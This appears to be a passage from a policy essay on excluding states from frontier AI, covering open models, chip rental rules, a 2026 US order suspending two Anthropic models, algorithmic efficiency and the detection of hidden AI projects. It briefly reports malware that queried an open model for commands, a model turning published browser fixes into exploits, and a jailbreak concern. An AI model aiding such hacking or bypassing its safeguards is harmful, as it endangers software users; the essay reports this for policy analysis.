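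Closed models keep a clear lead in professional work. On one test of such work, Claude Fable 5 scored 92 points above Kimi K3, a difference that means graders would prefer Fable's answer about 63% of the time. A business that can buy either model may well pay for the better one. But an excluded state often has no such choice, and its only alternative to Kimi K3 may be no capable model at all. Leicht's argument is about countries that can still import the best models. It explains why exclusion hurts, but it gives no reason to think that open models are of little use to states that have nothing else.

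Getting an open model to work inside an organisation may be a bigger problem than the model's quality. In Mozilla's survey of 1,411 developers, 27% said high infrastructure or computing costs were a challenge in using open models, while 17% said the models were not good enough. Developers were also 12 percentage points less likely to put open models into production than closed ones. The costs would be higher for a state under sanctions, since it pays smugglers' prices for chips.

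The military value of an open model depends largely on whether an opponent is racing to respond. Translating intercepted messages or planning deliveries of supplies requires a competent model, which stays just as useful when a rival has a better one. A rival's model matters more in hacking. AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as a window in which defenders with access to the best closed models can find and repair weaknesses before attackers get similar abilities from open ones. But many defenders are slow. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox security fixes that users had not yet received into working attacks on six versions of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each. An older model can therefore do real damage to ordinary targets, though having the most advanced model matters more against well-defended ones.

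### What sanctioned and restricted states do with open models

In 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's army had built a military question-answering tool, ChatBIT, on a Llama model from the American company Meta. Meta's licence forbade military use, but the company had no practical way to enforce it. T-Bank, a Russian bank under Western sanctions, built its T-Pro models on Qwen, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba.

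Russian hackers appear to have used Qwen too. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency response team described malware that it linked, with moderate confidence, to a Russian military intelligence group. The malware sent requests to a Qwen model on Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models, and received commands for searching the victim's computer. Hugging Face could have cut off that access, but it could not have stopped the hackers from using a copy they ran themselves.

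Iran and North Korea can obtain the same model files, if necessary through a third country, so both are more likely to run short of chips than of models. Outsiders can't easily tell how much either country uses the models, because a state that runs a model on its own machines leaves no usage records with the developer, and nobody tracks downloaded weights the way the IAEA tracks uranium. Outsiders find out mainly when someone publishes a paper, releases a derived model or gets caught. Public cases therefore understate use, probably most of all for North Korea, which publishes little.

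### The next release can stop

Nobody can recall model weights that are already public, but a state that relies on them depends on the developer to publish newer ones. Most of the best freely downloadable models come from China, so Beijing has the most influence over their supply.

In July 2026, Chinese officials reportedly talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the country's most advanced models. In a speech that month, President Xi Jinping called for openness in AI as well as security and control. Webster (2026) concluded in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the government had not yet decided how to balance these goals.

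On 16 October China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft covers models deployed abroad if they contain restricted technology, but exempts access through websites, apps and programming interfaces. It also excludes technology that is already public and would simplify licensing for open-source exports, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Exporters had to start registering certain transfers immediately, although the public consultation ran until 15 November. The strictest provision is a ban on exporting core technology from models trained on sensitive national data and from AI agents that serve defence, critical infrastructure or core government work, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026).

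So far the draft has not stopped the flow of models. An account affiliated with the state broadcaster said that DeepSeek and another developer, MiniMax, had completed registration and obtained open-source and overseas licensing rights, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026). Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro less than three weeks after the draft appeared. But the government can also refuse licences, and The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) reads the proposal as a signal that Beijing could stop the flow if it wished.

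Withholding model weights would be a clumsy way for China to put pressure on any one country. A nuclear supplier can refuse one buyer and still sell to others, but a company that publishes weights cannot choose who downloads them. Beijing would have to keep Kimi from everyone to deny it to a single state, and Chinese companies would lose much of the foreign following they have built. China could, however, stop publishing its best models and give the weights privately to friendly governments. Excluded states on good terms with Beijing, such as Iran, would then be much better off than those without its support.

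American policy could also reduce the supply. US companies publish capable open models, and Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that a new voluntary White House scheme for reviewing models for cyber risk does not cover open ones so far. Washington could also slow Chinese releases by limiting distillation, or training on the outputs of stronger models, which Mowshowitz believes contributed to Kimi K3.

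If all developers had stopped publishing weights on 3 December 2026, a state using Kimi K3.1 Pro would be about fifteen months behind the frontier a year later, and further behind if progress sped up. The model would still be able to do everything it could on the first day. A reactor eventually runs out of fuel if its foreign supplier stops deliveries, but a downloaded model works for as long as its owner has chips and electricity.

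## Can a state rent abroad what it may not own?

A state with too few chips at home can use foreign ones over the internet in two ways. In chip rental, a company pays for time on chips in a foreign data centre and trains or runs its own models there. With a hosted model, users send requests to a model that someone else has trained, such as Anthropic's Claude, and the developer keeps the weights, so users get only the model's answers. The provider can cut off either service remotely, but a company that rents chips can copy its trained model and take it home.

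Renting chips is also much cheaper than buying them, at least for a single training run. A run of 10²⁶ operations on 32,000 H200 chips takes 90 days, or about 69 million chip-hours. At an assumed $3 per chip-hour, renting would cost about $207 million. Buying the chips at $25,000 to $30,000 each would cost $800 million to $960 million.

Many states similarly pay foreign plants to enrich uranium for their power reactors. But the plant controls the level of enrichment, and the uranium it sends back would need further enrichment before anyone could use it in a bomb. A data centre, by contrast, returns whatever the customer has trained, and its owner may not know what that is.

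### How renting escaped the export rules

The main American law on dual-use exports, passed in 2018, gives the government power over the "export, re-export, and in-country transfer" of goods, software and technology, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026). When a Chinese company rents a chip in Malaysia, the chip stays in Malaysia and only data crosses the border.

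American officials decided long before the first AI chip controls that renting out computing capacity was not an export. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) told a company that the export rules did not apply to selling computing capacity for storing data or running set programs. When another company asked about software that customers use online without downloading it, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2014) kept to its position, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Neither opinion concerned a customer renting enough capacity to train a frontier model.

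A Chinese company could not avoid the chip controls by buying through a foreign subsidiary. Companies based in China have needed a licence wherever they operate since November 2023, and in May 2026 the bureau confirmed that this includes their subsidiaries abroad, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). But a Chinese company could generally rent chips owned by a Malaysian company without a licence. Freshfields reports that data-centre operators in South-East Asia and the Middle East built businesses on this difference.

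The Wall Street Journal described two cases in 2025. In one, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with 60 hard drives full of training data, because sending so much over the internet would have taken too long. They used the data to train a model on about 300 rented servers and then took the results home. In the other, a Shanghai company arranged to use about 2,300 Nvidia Blackwell chips that an Indonesian telecommunications company owned in Jakarta.

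### What the November 2026 rule changed

The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 avoids the legal difficulty by regulating the chips instead of the rental. Exporters need a licence if they know that a foreign data centre will use the chips to give Chinese companies more compute than the limit of 12 million units. The Jakarta chips total about seven times that limit.

The condition stays with the chips after the sale. Morrison Foerster explains that it also applies when a data centre later takes on such customers, even if the chips' current owner had no part in the original export. Nuclear suppliers likewise sell fuel but keep a veto over what the buyer does with it after use.

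Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". The Bureau of Industry and Security will decide each application on its merits. The bureau exempts commercial recommender systems, which pick products or videos for users, so a Chinese social media company can still rent large numbers of chips for that purpose.

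The rule restricts training more than the use of finished models. The limit applies to a single data centre or to several "linked" ones, which share resources and balance work among themselves as a unit. Chips that train a model together have to exchange results constantly, so a company that spread a training run over dozens of small data centres would be linking them. The work of serving users is easier to divide among separate sites. If 1,200 H200s serve a million users, the 760 that reach the limit could serve more than 600,000. A company might rent nearly 760 at each of several unconnected sites.

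The rule also works by controlling shipments to foreign data centres and transfers among them, so it does not obviously cover a Chinese company that rents chips inside the United States. Congress has considered giving the bureau power over remote access itself. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). At the end of July the bill was still waiting for a vote in the Senate, where an earlier version had stalled. The think tank IAPS supports the bill but argues in *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* that the Senate text defines cloud services too narrowly. A milder proposal, the Cloud Security Act, would let cloud companies voluntarily report customers they suspect of misuse. One of its sponsors said China should not be able to dodge the controls by "renting what they can't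 buy", according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026).

All of these measures depend on data centre operators knowing who their customers are. The November rule requires operators to investigate who owns or controls the companies they serve, which gives Chinese firms a reason to rent through shell companies.

### The eighteen days in June 2026

American allies can buy chips, so they have little need to rent them abroad under such rules. But they depend heavily on hosted models, and in June 2026 they lost access to two of the best ones.

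Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, according to the German broadcaster DW. Both were the same underlying model, but Fable 5 was open to the public, while Mythos 5 lacked some of the safeguards and went mainly to vetted organisations because it was so good at finding weaknesses in software. At 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a government letter ordering it to suspend access to both for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter (Bloomberg, *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). By about 10:30 that evening, the Associated Press was reporting that the models were offline (ABC News, *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline*, 2026).

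Fable and Mythos were offline for Americans too, because Anthropic had no practical way to apply the order selectively, according to *US Government orders Anthropic to shut down Fable and Mythos*. A developer cannot tell a customer's nationality from an email address and a payment card. Many requests also reach a model through other companies' software, so the developer may not know who is making them.

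The Trump administration said it feared that hostile actors could "jailbreak" the models, or trick them into ignoring their safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the letter gave no details and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of one narrow technique, which essentially consisted of asking Fable 5 to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration and found that it had turned up a few minor, already known weaknesses, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same. Anthropic had a commercial interest in playing down the problem, and the government did not publish evidence that would let outsiders judge.

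Anthropic said that the government had cited "national security authorities" as the legal basis for the order. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), describes the order as the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model. American rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as a "deemed export" to that person's home country, which helps explain how the order could cover Anthropic's own staff. But the order is hard to reconcile with the Commerce Department's earlier opinions. According to Wiley, the department had long held that a company exports nothing when it runs software on an American server and lets foreigners use it without downloading it. Customers were using Fable 5 this way. Anthropic obeyed within hours, so the order took effect before any court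 could consider its legality.

In its objection, Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a transparent, fair process set out in law and based on technical facts. It argued that perfect resistance to jailbreaks is probably impossible at present, and that if one narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, no leading developer could release anything new.

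In late June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The government lifted the controls entirely on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Sobhan reports that in exchange Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity to the government and cooperate on protocols for these and future models. Foreign governments were not parties to this agreement, although it determined when their citizens got the models back.

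The cutoff was mild in practice. Anthropic's other models stayed online, so customers lost only the frontier premium, the gap in usefulness between the best AI systems and the alternatives. But on 12 June they couldn't know how long the loss would last, because the government had not announced the order as temporary, according to Global Trade Alert's *U.S. Administration suspends foreign access to Anthropic’s Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The main alternatives were also American, and that same month OpenAI limited its newest model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners at the government's request. Some European lawmakers called Washington's power over such services a "kill switch".

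The order probably did not last partly because it inconvenienced Americans. A future order might be easier to sustain. Greenberg Traurig advises companies to identify which users are foreign nationals and prepare to block them. If such checks become routine, the government could cut off foreigners without inconveniencing its own citizens.

### Tarapur

India had a similar experience with nuclear fuel, though it unfolded much more slowly. In the 1960s the American company General Electric built two reactors at India's Tarapur power station, north of Mumbai. In 1963 the United States agreed to supply their enriched uranium for thirty years, and India promised to use no other fuel in them and to accept safeguards at the plant.

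Congress changed the terms after India's nuclear test. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978 required buyers of American nuclear exports to accept safeguards on all their nuclear activities, after a grace period of about two years. India refused. In 1980 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission opposed two further fuel shipments, and President Jimmy Carter overruled it. The House voted to stop them, but the Senate let them through by 48 votes to 46. In 1982 President Ronald Reagan and Prime Minister Indira Gandhi agreed that France would supply the fuel instead. China and Russia later supplied it too.

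India therefore had four years between the act and the French deal, while Anthropic's customers had about five hours. Tarapur could also keep running during the dispute, because a reactor runs for a year or more on the fuel in its core and its operator can store extra fuel. Customers of a hosted model, by contrast, cannot stockpile its answers to questions that have not yet come up.

Finding a substitute is quicker in AI, but the substitute is usually worse. French uranium worked as well in the reactors as American uranium, but getting governments to agree was difficult. A company that loses access to Fable 5 can send its requests to another model the same evening, but if it wants one that the US government cannot switch off, it may have to settle for an open model about six months behind.

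India also had leverage over the United States because the used fuel at Tarapur contained plutonium. India argued that it would be free to extract the plutonium if Washington broke the agreement, which gave American officials a strong reason to find another supplier and keep the safeguards in place. The user of a hosted model has no such leverage over the developer, and the developer may hold the user's data. Anthropic, for example, required 30 days' retention of customer data for Fable 5.

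Chip rental falls between these cases. The operator can lock a customer out immediately, but developers routinely save copies of a partly trained model, and a company that has sent a recent copy home can resume training on other chips. The grace period in the November rule would also give a Chinese company already renting 32,000 H200s time to complete a 90-day run before the deadline.

### Renting at home

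Many governments want "sovereign" AI, which they control themselves, and American companies have begun to sell it to them. Researchers at Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI studied such offerings from Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI and found that they often change the form of customers' dependence on American technology instead of reducing it (reported in Chang, 2026, *Sovereign AI promises independence, but often deepens reliance on US vendors*). The customer gains more control over where its data is stored and whose laws govern it, but not over the underlying technology.

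That kind of control would have helped little in June. The order depended on the user's nationality, so a French ministry would have lost access to Fable 5 even if the servers had been in Paris. A domestic data centre offers more protection if the state owns the chips and runs a model whose weights it holds.

### Who gains from renting

Renting is a way around exclusion when the customer gets something it can keep. A Chinese company that leases computing power in Malaysia for a few months to train a model can bring the weights home and keep them after the lease ends. The November rule can prevent future training runs of this kind, but it cannot take back models that Chinese companies have already trained abroad.

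A state that builds a model hosted abroad into its hospitals, tax offices and army gives the provider's government a new way to exclude it, and the risk grows with every service that comes to rely on the model. Friendly states are therefore the most exposed. Germany and Japan had a great deal to lose on 12 June, while Iran had little because American sanctions already barred it from such services.

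A state can protect its most important services by keeping an open model and some chips in reserve. The 1,200 H200 chips needed for a million users would cost $30 million to $36 million. The state would also have to pay for electricity and staff, and test the reserve regularly so that officials could switch to it within hours.

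## Do more efficient algorithms weaken exclusion over time?

AI researchers constantly find ways to do the same work with fewer chips, which makes chips a weaker chokepoint. They do this by raising algorithmic efficiency, which is how much capability a given amount of compute yields.

Some savings come from the design of the model. The transformer, introduced in 2017 and now the basis of nearly all language models, learns more from each operation than the LSTM, which it replaced. A "mixture of experts" model uses only part of its network to process each token. Other savings come from how the model is trained. In 2022, researchers showed that developers had been building models too large for the amount of text they trained on, and that training smaller models on more text gave better results for the same compute. Cleaner training data also helps.

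More efficient algorithms and cheaper chips can together cut the cost of training very quickly. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) reports that training a program to label 93% of the images in a standard test correctly cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. An excluded state cannot count on getting the cheaper chips. But an algorithm is information, and a state that learns it can do more with the chips it already has.

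### How fast the savings come

The compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year, according to the central estimate of Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They started from 1,324 scores that 179 models had achieved on 38 benchmarks, and used a statistical model to place all the AI models and benchmarks on one scale. They then assumed that

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

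where k measures how much a developer gains by using more compute with the same methods, and b measures how good the methods are. To find k, they compared models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama family, because Meta had used the same methods throughout each generation. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The yearly saving is therefore e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6.

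The range around this estimate runs from no saving to a fiftyfold saving a year, mostly because k is hard to measure. The first two Llama generations imply fivefold and fourfold savings a year, and the third implies twentyfold. When Ho and colleagues tracked the models with the best methods instead of the most capable models, their central estimate rose to ninefold.

An older study, Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models*, gave a much lower estimate of about 2.5 times a year, or 22,000 times in total from 2012 to 2023. It left out improvements made after the main phase of training, which have since become very important. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could change such estimates almost tenfold, and that better data may account for most of what researchers call algorithmic progress.

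AI companies can measure their own progress more directly. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth of capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. On the forum LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) called this bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters. A rule covering only runs above 10²⁶ operations would have missed most of Anthropic's models that year. Vladimir Nesov replied to the post that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, may still have exceeded that threshold.

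If 10²⁶ operations are enough for most of these models, a state could train them by running 32,000 H200 chips for 90 days each. But a state with only those chips would not match Anthropic. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. At the $3 per chip-hour assumed earlier, renting chips for one run of 10²⁶ operations would cost about 2% of that. Much of the rest pays for serving customers and running experiments, and Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

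### Who benefits from the savings

The table shows how many H200 chips a 90-day run would need to reach a capability that takes 32,000 of them today. The yearly rates are assumptions taken from the three estimates above, and any of them could change.

| Yearly saving | Chips needed today | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 32,000 | 12,800 | 5,100 |
| 6 times | 32,000 | 5,300 | 900 |
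| 9 times | 32,000 | 3,600 | 400 |

As the cost of a given level of performance falls, more actors can reach it, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. At the middle rate, a project that draws 22 megawatts today would draw about 0.6 megawatts in two years, making it much harder to notice.

The access effect also weakens any government limit on computing power. The November 2026 rule on foreign data centres, for example, sets the limit at the equivalent of about 760 H200s. If methods improve sixfold a year, a capability that would take those chips more than ten years to reach today would take them about 105 days by late 2028. The Bureau of Industry and Security would have to keep lowering the limit to preserve its effect, and each reduction would bring more ordinary businesses under the rule.

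But the leader can use the better methods too. Pilz and colleagues describe a performance effect, in which a given investment buys higher performance over time, so whoever invests most usually reaches new capabilities first. The leader stays ahead even in their basic model, which holds everyone's spending constant. In practice, leaders have raised their spending much faster than others, which widens the gap.

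Suppose that a leader and an excluded state start level and that both improve their methods sixfold a year. The leader also quadruples its compute every year, while the state's hardware stays fixed. Quadrupling is an assumption too, though You finds that Anthropic's spending on compute has grown about fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. "Effective compute" means the number of chips multiplied by the gain from better methods. After two years:

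- the state's effective compute has grown 6 × 6 = 36 times;
- the leader's has grown 24 × 24 = 576 times;
- the leader is therefore 16 times ahead.

The difference looks smaller when measured in time. The leader reached the state's new level after about thirteen and a half months, so the state is ten and a half months behind. Its lag grows by about five months for every year that its hardware stays the same. Whether exclusion has weakened therefore depends on the excluding states' goal. Exclusion is working if they wanted to stay ahead, but if they wanted to keep a particular capability from the state, they have only delayed it.

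A lead in compute matters more for some tasks than for others. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so a developer with a thousand times more compute can now improve on them very little. Pilz and colleagues call this a performance ceiling and point out that smaller actors catch up once leaders reach it. An excluded state therefore loses little if the tasks it cares about have low ceilings, which may be true of reading forms or transcribing speech.

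### Methods that work best on a large scale

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) found that the proportion of compute a better method saves can differ between small and large training runs, whereas the calculation assumes it is the same. The researchers removed a small transformer's modern features one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same accuracy. Together, the features reduced the compute needed by a factor of less than 10. Published results for improvements they had not tested added another factor of less than 10, so the total saving at small scale was less than 100-fold, compared with 22,000-fold in the older estimate.

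Much of the difference came from the transformer. When Gundlach and colleagues set an easy accuracy target, a transformer needed about 8 times less compute than an LSTM, but with a harder target it needed 29 times less. They extrapolated these trends to the size of training runs in 2023. At that size, the switch to transformers and the better balance between model size and data accounted for 88% of the gains they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale. They conclude that algorithmic progress has helped developers with a lot of compute more than those with little. But they extrapolated a long way, since the largest transformer they trained had 29 million parameters, about a hundred-thousandth as many as Kimi K3.

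This finding matters most for states with a few dozen chips. In the example, the run that 900 chips can complete after two years still takes about 2.8 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly half as many as Epoch AI estimates for Kimi K2.5. A state working at that scale would get most of the benefit of transformers and similar methods, but not of new methods that help only in much larger runs.

The AI strategy researcher Tom Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, shows how to measure that loss. He is asking whether AI could rapidly improve itself without more hardware, but the same calculation applies to a state whose hardware is fixed. In his invented example, a company trains a model with 10²⁵ operations and a year later trains a better one with 3 × 10²⁵. The old methods would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the new model, so the efficiency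 gain appears to be about 3.3 times. With the new methods but only the original 10²⁵ operations, the gain would have been 2.5 times, which is the figure that applies to the state. Davidson suspects that the real difference is small over a single year, and wants companies to publish the data that would settle it.

Some of this bias towards large developers may be a matter of choice. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that researchers may have found methods suited to large training runs because they expected to have more compute each year. Researchers who expected no more chips might look for different methods. Chatham House rejects the idea that chips are a permanent chokepoint, citing efficiency gains like those of DeepSeek, which built competitive models cheaply by managing memory better and training on synthetic data. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation,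 notes that better algorithms may cut the cost of existing capabilities faster than they create new ones, which would help excluded states.

### Methods that companies keep secret

An excluded state also has to learn the new methods, and leading companies have become reluctant to share them. Pilz and colleagues recount that OpenAI described the design, data and algorithms of GPT-2 when it published the model in 2019, but disclosed almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. More recently, Anthropic gave unusually close access to its research to METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying it was protecting "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

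Secrecy could matter a great deal. If it held the state in the example to a threefold gain each year, the state would need 3,600 chips after two years instead of 900, and the leader would be 64 times ahead instead of 16. However, staff change employers, secrets leak and rival teams make the same discoveries independently. Open models trail the best closed ones by only about three to ten months, which suggests new methods, or substitutes for them, spread quickly. Distillation may be part of the reason the lag is so short, since it passes on some of a model's abilities without revealing how its developer produced them.

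A state that tries to invent its own methods also needs chips, because researchers have to test their ideas. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a guest article published by Epoch AI, found that the largest past advances took a lot of compute to develop and confirm. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, models the pace of software progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45. In this model, a state with as many researchers as the leader but a tenth of the research compute would progress about 35% as fast. The exponents are assumptions, but the general point that having less compute slows progress does not depend on their exact values.

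Tadepalli uses the same model to strengthen the case for restricting research compute. METR attributed 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI itself, but Tadepalli argues that AI's share falls below half once the extra compute for experiments is counted. If so, denying a state chips would do more to stop it from inventing new methods than to stop it from copying old ones.

### The gas centrifuge

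Uranium enrichment went through a similar change. *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025) quotes the nuclear engineer R. Scott Kemp, who wrote that an early enrichment plant used nearly three times as much electricity as the industrial city of Detroit. By the 1960s, a centrifuge plant able to supply enough enriched uranium for one bomb a year would have fitted in a school cafeteria and run on a single diesel generator. A state using centrifuges needed less money and industry, and could hide its plant much more easily.

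In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, Kemp (2014) argued that supply-side controls, which try to prevent proliferation by withholding technology, had been undermined. Kemp thought that nearly all states could build the basic centrifuge of the 1960s without foreign help or controlled goods, whereas many policymakers believed that all but a few advanced countries would have to import the equipment for a bomb.

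Kemp examined 21 centrifuge programmes, according to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014). MIT News reported his conclusion that existing non-proliferation policies would not have stopped past efforts to develop the technology. Because secret plants were also very hard to detect, he wanted governments to pay more attention to why states seek the bomb. Peter Jenkins, a retired British diplomat, welcomed the debate in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation* but doubted that one article would settle a question that had divided American experts since 1945.

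No further state has acquired nuclear weapons since Kemp's article appeared. This is consistent with his argument, which was about what states could do, because most states had decided against the bomb. A chokepoint can therefore weaken for decades without many new nuclear powers emerging. Governments have less reason to hold back from AI, so a weaker chokepoint on AI is likely to have a larger effect.

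The centrifuge helped newcomers to nuclear technology more than better algorithms help newcomers to AI. A state that could build its own centrifuges no longer needed the suppliers' equipment, but a state with the best algorithms still needs chips. Cheaper enrichment also did little for the established nuclear powers, which already had enough material for large arsenals. The centrifuge therefore had a strong access effect and almost no performance effect. A leading AI company, by contrast, can apply every improvement in its methods to more chips than an excluded state has.

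## Without a test explosion, who can tell that a state has succeeded?

A nuclear test shows the builders whether their design works, but it also alerts other governments and proves that the state has a bomb. An AI developer can test a model thousands of times in private and then decide what to reveal. This makes it harder for rivals to know how far an excluded state has got and to choose a moment to attack.

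### How outsiders detect a nuclear test

The United States discovered the first Soviet nuclear test, held in August 1949, through routine air sampling over the Pacific, according to the US National Academies. Aircraft carried paper filters that caught radioactive particles. Some senior officials refused to believe the American monopoly had ended until they saw further intelligence, according to an essay on AI and nuclear deterrence from the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US Military Academy.

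The CTBTO, the body preparing for a 1996 treaty that bans all nuclear explosions, runs a worldwide network to detect nuclear tests, although the treaty is not yet in force. Seismic stations record shock waves in the ground, and other stations record sound in the oceans and very low-pitched sound in the air, according to the CTBTO's *Verification regime*. A fourth kind samples the air for radioactive particles and gases. An explosion pushes rock outwards in every direction, while in most earthquakes two blocks of rock slide past each other, so seismologists can usually tell the two apart. Radioactive gas leaking from the ground can then confirm that the explosion was nuclear. Roughly nine in ten of the 337 planned stations and laboratories already work, and the network detected every test that North Korea has declared, according to the CTBTO's *The International Monitoring System*.

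Even a detected test leaves some questions open. North Korea's sixth and latest test, in September 2017, shook the ground like a magnitude 6.3 earthquake. Estimates of its power run from about 50 to 400 kilotons of TNT, and outsiders could not confirm North Korea's claim that it was a hydrogen bomb. But nobody could doubt that the country had a powerful nuclear device.

### Bombs without tests

A state can have a bomb without testing one. The simplest design fires one piece of highly enriched uranium into another, and American engineers trusted it enough that the United States dropped one on Hiroshima without testing it first. South Africa chose the same design. In 1993 President F. W. de Klerk announced that the country had secretly built six such devices and then dismantled them. It had prepared a test site in the Kalahari Desert, but a Soviet satellite photographed the site in 1977 and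 foreign pressure stopped the planned test. South Africa's leaders still thought a test could be useful as a signal. In a serious crisis they meant to hint at the weapons first, then tell Western governments privately, and explode one only if that failed.

Israel neither confirms nor denies that it has nuclear weapons, but other governments treat its arsenal as real, and outside experts estimate that it has about 90 warheads. Some of the best public evidence came from Mordechai Vanunu, a technician who gave photographs of the Dimona nuclear plant to a British newspaper in 1986. A US satellite recorded a double flash near the South Atlantic in 1979 that may have been an Israeli test, but experts still disagree about it.

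Because a test may come too late or never, inspectors concentrate on fissile material. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, explain that a state can assemble a weapon in a small laboratory, whereas enriching uranium or extracting plutonium requires large installations or gives off detectable emissions. Inspectors can also use the amount of material they find to estimate how many bombs it could make.

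Allison and Herzog fear that AI will make nuclear programmes harder to detect by replacing scarce experts and letting states simulate work that once required conspicuous tests. They model a race between the ability to evade detection, which starts at 20 on their scale, and the ability to detect, which starts at 50. They chose these values to reflect the common view that detection is ahead today, so the model illustrates how that lead could disappear but cannot predict when.

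### What an AI project shows

An AI project also leaves traces, including its electricity use, buildings, chip purchases, staff and published results. Scher and Thiergart (2025) estimate in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which have about the same peak speed as the H200, draw 130 megawatts. At that rate, the 32,000 chips in the earlier example would need about 42 megawatts including their servers, roughly twice what the chips draw alone.

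Purchases leave records too. Scher and colleagues argue in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) that even a classified government programme has probably bought its chips through traceable channels at some point. People who work on a secret project may also talk about it. Baker and colleagues note in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) that whistleblower programmes could work even if a state split its project among fairly small sites, where satellite images help less.

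A halt in scientific publishing can also be a clue. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he warned Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb. This clue is less useful in AI, because companies now keep their methods secret for commercial reasons.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, conclude that such traces would let outsiders detect most undeclared data centres drawing more than about 10 megawatts, mainly by satellite, but that smaller ones are much harder to detect. The 10-megawatt figure is based on a single open study, in which an image classifier found every site above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may do better. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that a state that set out to conceal its project could hide a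 site with the equivalent of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though they think the upper end of that range would be difficult.

As algorithms become more efficient, more projects will need less than 10 megawatts. The 42-megawatt project will fall below 10 within a year if savings stay sixfold. Most excluded states want only to reach last year's level. A state trying to lead the world still has to build on a far larger scale, so rivals are more likely to detect its project early.

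Chip records offer a second way to look for hidden projects. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. But its catalogue of large data centres covered only 15% of the chips, so researchers often know who owns a chip without knowing where it is.

Inspectors with legal access could find many more chips. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed a deal called Plan A, under which the United States and China would audit each other's chips. *Introducing Plan A* (2026) estimates that the two governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips. The remaining 1.5% of today's 20.2 million chips would be about 300,000. If they were as fast as H200s, they could carry out nine runs of 10²⁶ operations at once. The group says in *Additional research for Plan A* that it has "substantial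 uncertainty" about covert projects. The estimate also depends on both governments cooperating, and a state outside the deal would have no obligation to cooperate.

### What the building cannot show

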